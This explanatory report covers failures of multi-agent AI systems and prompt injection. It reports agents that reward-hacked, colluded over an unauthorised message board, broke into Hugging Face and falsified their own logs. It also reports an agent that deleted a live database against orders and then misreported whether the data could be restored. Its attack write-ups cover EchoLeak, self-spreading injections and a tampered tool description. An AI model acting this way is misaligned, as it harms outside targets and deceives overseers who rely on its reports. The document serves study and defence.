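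A checker can help a great deal if it inspects every step, sends the errors it finds back for correction and never spoils correct work.

| Checker | Errors left at each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | about 67% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 0.4% | about 92% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 1.6% | about 72% |

The bottom row shows what a firm might get if its checker has the same blind spots as the workers. If the model misreads an unusual tax code when processing a claim, a second copy of the model is likely to misread it when checking the claim. The firm could easily miss this problem, because the same checker might catch 80% of errors in a trial that used errors from other systems.

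These figures assume that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at any other. Real errors tend to cluster, because a difficult claim causes errors at several steps, and this clustering raises the share of claims the chain gets right. If every step made its errors on the same 2% of claims, the chain would get the other 98% right. At the opposite extreme, where no claim has more than one error, the figure is 60%. So 67% is probably somewhat too low for a chain whose steps really are 98% reliable.

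Bunching between a worker and its checker has the opposite effect, because the checker then misses the errors it is there to find. Early errors also do damage that the table leaves out. A step that is 98% reliable on clean input may do much worse after an earlier step has picked the wrong customer. This doesn't change the 67%, because the chain had already failed by then, but the final result may be much further from the truth.

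### One model, a thousand firms

Correlated failures, unlike errors in a chain, can occur without any link between the agents. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice to each of a thousand firms, and each firm's agent gets 2% of invoices wrong. If the errors are independent, about twenty firms will make a mistake, few enough for the supplier to sort out by telephone. Now suppose all the agents run on one model, which misreads one page layout in fifty and reads the rest correctly. If the supplier's invoices use that layout, all thousand firms will get them wrong on the same day. The average error rate is 2% in both cases, so a test that measures only the average won't reveal the difference.

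When agents share a flaw, comparing their answers doesn't reveal it. A firm that asks a second agent, or a competitor, will get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation. Most agent products depend on a few model families, and Hammond and colleagues add that even models from different makers share much of their training data.

Agents may also come to agree by reading one another's answers, a failure that Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from teams of agents that estimated the odds of future events. In one team, having the agents criticise one another's forecasts eliminated the correct view, which a minority had held at first.

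One remedy is to mix models, so that one catches errors another misses. Mixing also weakened collusion in the pricing experiments. But it can make coordination harder, because agents with different training may follow different conventions, as the driving experiment shows. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents derived from the same model may predict one another more easily. A firm might therefore prefer similar agents for work they do together and a different model to check that work.

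### Cascades and the 2010 flash crash

In a cascade, one agent's faulty output becomes another's input. Hammond and colleagues measured a simple cascade by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times in succession, in different styles such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, they tested whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts per rewrite. An editor who compared only two neighbouring versions could let a loss that small pass. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and asking for a humorous version invites some loss of detail.

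An error can seem more credible as it passes from one agent to the next. In another of the forecasting teams, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The team ended with a confident probability based on very little evidence.

In an earlier and much larger case, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same time the day before, as high-frequency trading programs bought and sold. Such programs form a feedback loop because they react to prices and their trades move prices. When one sells, the price drops, other programs may take the drop as a signal to sell, and their sales push the price lower still.

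Later studies concluded that the trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Each program could do this while correctly following its rules on the prices it saw, and a test of any one of them on an ordinary day's prices would have found nothing wrong. Many of the programs also used similar strategies and the same signals, so they tended to act at the same moment, and such a correlated response can grow into a cascade.

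Hammond and colleagues stress that events moved faster than the people in charge could react. Trading had to stop for a time. A slower loop can escalate just as far if nobody is watching. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Office agents take seconds or minutes per step rather than fractions of a second, but a manager who checks their work once a day will still react much more slowly than they act.

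### Are several agents better than one?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types, based on traces, the step-by-step records of what the teams did. Those who labelled the traces agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the dataset later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams, labelled by a language model.

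The 14 types of failure fall into three groups. Some come from the design of the system, as when an agent departs from the task it received. Others arise between agents, when one ignores another's message or carries on with an unclear request instead of asking. The rest are failures of checking, such as stopping too soon or approving a wrong answer. The systems that Cemri and colleagues tested with GPT-4o and Claude 3 failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. A single agent might have failed the same tasks, so these rates don't show that teamwork caused the failures.

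In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a fair comparison of single agents and teams by giving both the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including web research, office work and programming. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers a program joined together, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two.

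On average, teams performed almost the same as a single agent (−0.3%), but the results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, single agents scored 35% and teams with a coordinator scored 63%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing. The team also used much of its budget on messages.

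Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set. The exact threshold is uncertain because it rests on six task sets, two of them with only 20 tasks each. But the effect is plausible, because coordination uses up part of the budget and there is less to gain when one agent already does well. If so, stronger models should weaken the case for teams on any given task. The experiment gave single agents and teams equal budgets, so it doesn't cover firms that add agents in order to use more computing power on a problem.

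Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the working records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. The independent teams failed about 63% of tasks, 1.2 times the single agents' rate of about 53%. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success. Errors could not have passed between the independent agents, because they never read one another's output, but no one compared their answers either.

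Coordinators were especially good at catching cases where agents overlooked something already established. Single agents made this error at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for agents with a coordinator. But in the most elaborate design, which had both a coordinator and side conversations, 12.4% of errors came from misread messages, clashing assignments or agents with different versions of the facts, compared with 1.8% under a coordinator alone.

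### A market where the first offer wins

Unlike agents on a team, agents in a market work for different owners. To study them, Microsoft researchers simulated a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent received a request, such as a certain Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. Its score was the value of the order minus the price, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing.

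When the search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best total result possible in the market. They did less well when they had to write their own searches. As the list of results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run at its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

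Timing had the strongest effect. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. The researchers estimated that a fast reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable for one customer in a hurry. But when every customer's agent does it, a restaurant gains more from a faster agent than from lower prices or better food, and a rival with a better offer loses the sale because it responded a moment later. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race for speed. They did not observe one, since the businesses in their market could not learn from past sales. Real businesses can, and would probably learn quickly that faster responses win more sales.

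### Which failures will better models remove?

A software engineer may object that many of these problems are old. Programs have always passed bad data to one another, and many failures in agent teams are just mistakes by one weak model. This is true of much of the evidence. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team system running on a small model and found that 57% of its failures on a mathematics test came from answers in the wrong format. Better models make fewer such mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories of Cemri and colleagues to three models and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash, which was also more accurate at diagnosing faults.

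The market failure caused by agents taking the first offer may also be fixable within each agent. A developer could require an agent to wait for three offers and compare them, and good offers would win sales again without any change to the businesses.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not be enough to stop agents from failing together, and this seems right for failures of design. If nobody has decided which of two agents owns an incoming email, both may reply to it, even with better models. Whoever sets up the system can assign an owner in a minute, much as engineers stop two programs from writing to the same file.

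Hammond and colleagues expect one of their three failures, miscoordination, to diminish as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. The other two, conflict and collusion, may get worse because they arise from the agents' incentives, which more capable agents follow more effectively. An experiment they describe, by Motwani and colleagues, offers some support. Models tried to pass hidden messages in harmless-looking text while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. The researchers had assigned the models this task, so the result reflects their ability to do it, not their inclination.

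One way to tell a single agent's fault from a failure of the group is to leave the agent unchanged and replace the agents around it. An agent that misreads dates whichever agents it works with has an ordinary fault. The German petrol stations' software raised margins only where the competitor had adopted such software too, so better testing of a single station's program would not have revealed the problem. Correlated failures also count as group failures by this test, since an agent's blind spot does far more harm when its checker, or agents at a thousand other firms, share it. Greater accuracy makes such failures rarer, but it may also persuade more firms to rely on the same model.

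The remedy depends on who has authority over the agents. An employer can put a lock on the meeting-room calendar and limit each team to one room, but two competing shops cannot impose such rules on each other's software.

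## How can an attack on one agent spread to others?

The links that carry mistakes from one agent to the next can also carry an attacker's instructions. Attackers usually start with prompt injection, which means placing text in something an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. They don't need a password or have to break into a computer. If the agent then repeats the instruction in a message or a file, the attack can reach agents that never handled the original text.

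### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Older software had a similar problem. Websites once built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and a visitor could type something that the database ran as a command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

The harness gives a language model its instructions and the email as one text, with no separate channel for either. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that any part of this text can act as an instruction, and that software can't check free-form language against a fixed pattern as it would a date or a postcode. Ignoring everything that looks like an instruction wouldn't work either, because a user who says "deal with this email" wants the agent to follow some of the instructions in it.

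Developers label the parts of the text by origin and train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything from outside, but no program enforces that priority. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) finds that labeling and training reduce confusion between the user's instructions and outside text, although sophisticated attacks still succeed.

A successful injection can make an agent take an action, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. OpenAI demonstrated this on its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a hostile email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that the same email, sent to a thousand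 inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it.

### One line in a supplier's email

Suppose a firm runs two agents. The inbox agent reads incoming mail and routes work. The accounts agent maintains supplier records, prepares payments, and accepts requests only from inside the firm. An email arrives that seems to come from a regular supplier. Most of it is an ordinary question about a delivery, but one line, written for software rather than people, contains a request to send future payments to a different bank account.

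The inbox agent answers the question about the delivery and sends the accounts agent a short request to update the bank details. The accounts agent acts on the inbox agent's requests without checking where they came from, so it changes the record. The firm then pays the supplier's next genuine invoice, for €8,000, into the attacker's account.

A clerk who saw the original email might have become suspicious, but the accounts agent received only a tidy internal request.

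| Point in the chain | Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A filter looks for injected instructions | Removes the line, if the filter recognises it |
| The inbox agent writes its request | A fixed form allows only an invoice number, an amount and a due date | Leaves no room for new bank details |
| The accounts agent receives the request | The harness labels it as coming from an outside email, and blocks bank changes with that label | Leaves the record unchanged |
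| The record is about to change | An employee phones the supplier on the number already on file | The supplier denies having asked |
| The payment is about to leave | The firm holds the first payment to any new account for two days | Gives staff time to notice, if they look |

Only the filter has to detect the hostile line. The form, the label and the phone call would work even if the line fooled both models, because ordinary software or a person applies them. The firm would need to put the same block on changes to existing supplier records that Microsoft's invoice agent puts on new records.

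### What makes the spread possible

Attacks on agents depend on some or all of four conditions: exposure to outside text, access to private data, the power to act or send information, and trust between agents. An attacker needs the first three to steal documents, but only exposure to outside text and the power to act to divert a payment. Trust between agents lets the attack spread, and it also means that no single agent has to meet all the other conditions.

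In the example, each agent would look safe to a reviewer who examined it alone. The inbox agent can't pay anyone, and the accounts agent never reads outside mail. Once the two are linked, however, text from an outside email can influence payments. Dividing work among agents for safety therefore gives a firm little protection unless it also restricts what the agents pass to each other. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), messages between agents are usually trusted and unfiltered.

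An agent working in an office can't easily avoid reading outside text. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the browser's agent did.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined the first three conditions in ordinary office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential files, even if the recipient never opened the email or clicked on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a normal work question, Copilot searched their mail and documents, retrieved the hostile email, and followed the instructions in it. It then put confidential information into its answer, formatted so that the employee's own software sent the information out when it displayed the answer.

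Copilot had no permission to send email by itself, so a reviewer who checked its permitted actions could have concluded that it could not send data to outsiders. Microsoft had also installed a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links and a limit on which sites an answer could contact, but the researchers got past all three.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

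Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting real data from an AI product in use. *Trust No AI* (2024) had already described a similar Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, but exploiting it required the victim to click a link. In 2025, a related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data went out from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might have left no trace on the victim's computer or in the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and again there was no sign of a public campaign against users.

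### Text that copies itself

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak each involved one agent. An attack can spread to others if the hostile text also makes the agent repeat that text in its output, which the next agent then reads. Morris II, a 2024 experiment named after an early internet worm, showed that this was feasible in applications built on language models. *Prompt Infection* (2024) then tested it on agents that message one another directly, and self-copying text was more effective than text that didn't copy itself in most of the scenarios.

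Whether such text dies out or keeps spreading depends on how many further agents each compromised agent affects, as with an infectious disease. Suppose an agent that obeys the text passes it to five others, and each of those obeys 30% of the time. Each compromised agent then compromises 1.5 more on average, and the tenth round alone adds about 58, provided enough uncompromised agents remain. If a defence cuts the 30% to 10%, each compromises only 0.5 more on average, and the whole outbreak compromises about one further agent. A defence can therefore stop the spread even if it fails one time in ten. In *Prompt Infection*, labelling messages from other agents significantly reduced the spread when combined with other defences.

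Memory makes an outbreak harder to end. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes agents that save hostile text to a file and load it in a later session, so deleting the original email doesn't help. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that poisoned memory was one of four ways research teams broke agents within ten days in July 2026.

The experiments on self-copying text mostly used simple teams of agents, and newer models may resist better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task found a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol did what the posts urged in 52% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, although it engaged with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't a rate to expect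 in normal use. The test also covered only one kind of message board.

### Tampered add-ons

An attacker can also put a hostile instruction in a tool's description, which the model reads. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in April 2025. The firm built a tool that supplied a random fact of the day and connected it to an agent that also had a genuine WhatsApp tool. The fact-of-the-day tool later changed its own description to one that caused the agent to misuse the WhatsApp tool and send the user's message history to a stranger.

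Asking the user for approval didn't stop the attack, because the agent acted through a tool the user had already approved. A filter on incoming mail would have missed it too. A harness could prevent the attack by storing each tool's description when the user first approves it and blocking the tool if the description changes.

### Borrowed authority

An agent with wide permissions can do harm without any hostile text when it acts for someone with narrow ones. Suppose a personnel agent can read every salary because it works for the payroll manager, and a trainee asks it for the average pay in their team of two. If the agent checks only its own permissions, it answers, and the trainee can work out their colleague's salary.

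The remedy is to apply the permissions of whoever made the request. This is simple with one agent but harder in a chain, where the last agent has to identify whom the first one was acting for.

Attackers can use prompt injection to borrow an agent's authority. The sender of an EchoLeak email had no access to the company's files, and used Copilot's access instead. Browsers have long stopped a page on one site from reading a user's data on another, but a browser agent that is logged in to both can carry the data across. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes a successful theft of this kind from ChatGPT Atlas in early 2026, and reports that several other browser agents met the preconditions for one. In those browsers, keeping data on different sites separate now depends on the agent resisting prompt injection.

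### How often attacks succeed

The broadest measurement comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools for tasks such as sorting email (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%).

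The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for a single exchange. But an email that works 0.5% of the time would still compromise about five agents if sent to a thousand inboxes. Using several models only partly protects against this, because the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

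For the effect of defences, most of the available figures are Anthropic's own. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

| Model | Task | What counts as success | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Using a graphical interface | At least one of 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browsing | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
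| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Browsing | Each attempt | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding, against a stronger automated attacker | Each attempt | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Progress against browsing attacks looks fast, but the way the test was designed may explain part of the fall. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with attacks that people had developed against an older model, and an attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 might do better. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each. That is more than a real attacker usually gets, and Anthropic regards the result as a stress test.

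In all the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 obeyed the attackers. Anthropic's system hands a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects risky cybersecurity content, and this safeguard weakened the defence against the attacks. Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 cases it handled itself, though these may have been the milder ones.

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies. It estimates how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sets of attacks differed slightly, and Astra ran with its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 ran without its safeguards against prompt injection.

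### Can anyone solve it?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It trains its agents against an automated attacker to make new attacks harder to find. In its internal tests, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, reducing successful attacks by a factor of about 18. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

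The Decoder is more hopeful, calling it "a big deal" that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against any use where an injection could do irreversible damage. He argues that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed even in a case where 6,000 attempts had failed. After 6,000 independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000, and after 129 it could be one in 43. These limits apply only to attacks like those already tried, and attackers will look for other kinds.

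Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that contain the damage when a model does follow a malicious instruction. In one design, the agent draws up a fixed list of steps from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside. A second model, which has no tools, then reads the email and returns only specified items, such as an amount and a date. A hostile email could still supply a false amount, but it couldn't add a step that changes the bank details.

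However, such an agent can't respond to anything unexpected in the email, and that ability is often why people want an agent rather than a script. Existing products already give up some usefulness for security in smaller ways. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using outside email in some contexts, and Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. OpenAI advises people to use its browser agent logged out where they can, but a logged-out agent can't read their mail or change their bookings.

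The two positions are compatible. Developers may never train a model that recognises every hostile instruction, but a firm can arrange its agents so that an instruction the model misses can't move money. The resulting loss of flexibility matters little for routine payments, but it removes much of the appeal of a personal assistant whose owner wants it to handle whatever comes up.

A firm also cannot impose such a design on agents it does not control. An airline's service agent, for example, has to treat every message from a traveller's assistant as outside text, even when the traveller is honest, because the assistant may have read a hostile web page.

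## What has gone wrong so far, and what do the incidents show?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took many of their instructions from one another, through a message board that OpenAI had never authorised, and not from an attacker's email. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days spent examining the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They took no payment, though OpenAI could remove non-public information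 from what they published.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that protect its products. It relied on isolation instead, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells, also took part.

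The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents for it in a shared service that supplied them with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems around that time.

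OpenAI missed two more chances to intervene. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and disabled the shared service. The security team cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the board or understand its significance, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. There may have been earlier warnings too. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a New York Times report that top executives had ignored two employees' security concerns months before.

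On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One of them had found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data.

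Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July it received an alert about a different attack, by its agents on its own internal systems. Staff connected the two attacks on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link the next day. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so the link might have been discovered without the alert.

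### Why the agents did it

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the developers did not intend. It had grown more common during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit, so the training reinforced the behaviour.

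The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to use what they had learned. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that spent more effort were more likely to reach the board. Giving agents credit for reporting a task as broken might have removed much of the pressure. OpenAI is now adding such rewards to its training.

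During the intrusion, the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many early accounts described the intrusion as a theft of answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents spent days on an intrusion that could not have raised their scores.

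The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Both say the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But investigators also depend on these records, and a falsified record would mislead them too.

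### What the group added

The board spread goals as well as information. One agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had authorised anything. The post worked like a prompt injection, but it came from another agent working on the same test.

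Agents also divided up the work. During its active periods, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and many recipients passed parts of their work to others. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but give the others useful information.

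More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way quickly joined in. Others recognised the activity as unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Training agents to refuse more often would help, but a few refusals make little difference when hundreds of other agents can take over the work.

The fault lay partly in the individual agents and partly in the group. On 8 May, before any message board existed, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get around its internet restrictions. The board later let agents build on what earlier ones had learned, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. Testing one agent at a time could therefore have revealed the cheating but given little idea of what 700 agents would do with it.

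OpenAI reports that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved these monitors with hindsight, so this is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of incident. The reports of 27 June and late May also show that people have to act on what monitoring finds. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how far the wording contributed.

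### Other tests that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

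In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

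AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't need to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do. The actions took place from 25 July to 28 July, when general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

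Agents were linked here as well. One left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nobody had connected these agents or was watching for a connection through a public website.

AISI could not at first tell whether the agent had treated its targets as fictional. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. A belief that the test was fictional is therefore not enough to explain the behaviour.

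Such a belief may explain more of what happened at Anthropic, where a simulation had an unintended connection to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the test instructions described a simulation without internet access. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and in another Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

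In October Anthropic published a wider review of unintended actions on real websites. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which had been told to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip about a possible sighting through the page's form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

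The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the actions in its review as "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip looks more like the result of a gap in the instructions, and making Claude more willing to stop would not have closed that gap. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

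OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites in 53 instances. These agents exposed users' images even though they were not part of a product. The AI Incident Database lists this separately from the Hugging Face case. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports the disclosure alongside dozens of other incidents that affected outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, adds that agents read data from the US Census Bureau and reposted data from the country's financial regulator.

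### Failures in products and at work

Well-documented failures of agents in ordinary use are smaller and mostly involve one agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes, then wrongly said that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised to keep the databases that agents use for development separate from live ones.

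The second case is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025 by deleting and rebuilding the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions and argued that any other tool could have caused the same problem. Both explanations can be true. An agent without permission to delete the environment could not have caused the interruption, and Replit's remedy also works by limiting what an agent can reach.

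Neither case involved agents influencing one another. Interaction between programs has caused harm in ordinary use, but the best evidence comes from older, simpler software, such as the pricing programs at German petrol stations. The clearest group failures among agents built on language models have so far occurred in tests.

| Case | Setting | Agents | Harm | Time to detection | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
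| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test | About 1,200, of which 700 joined the intrusion | Stolen credentials, code and some internal data | 8 days from the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's alert | Impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and a shared message board |
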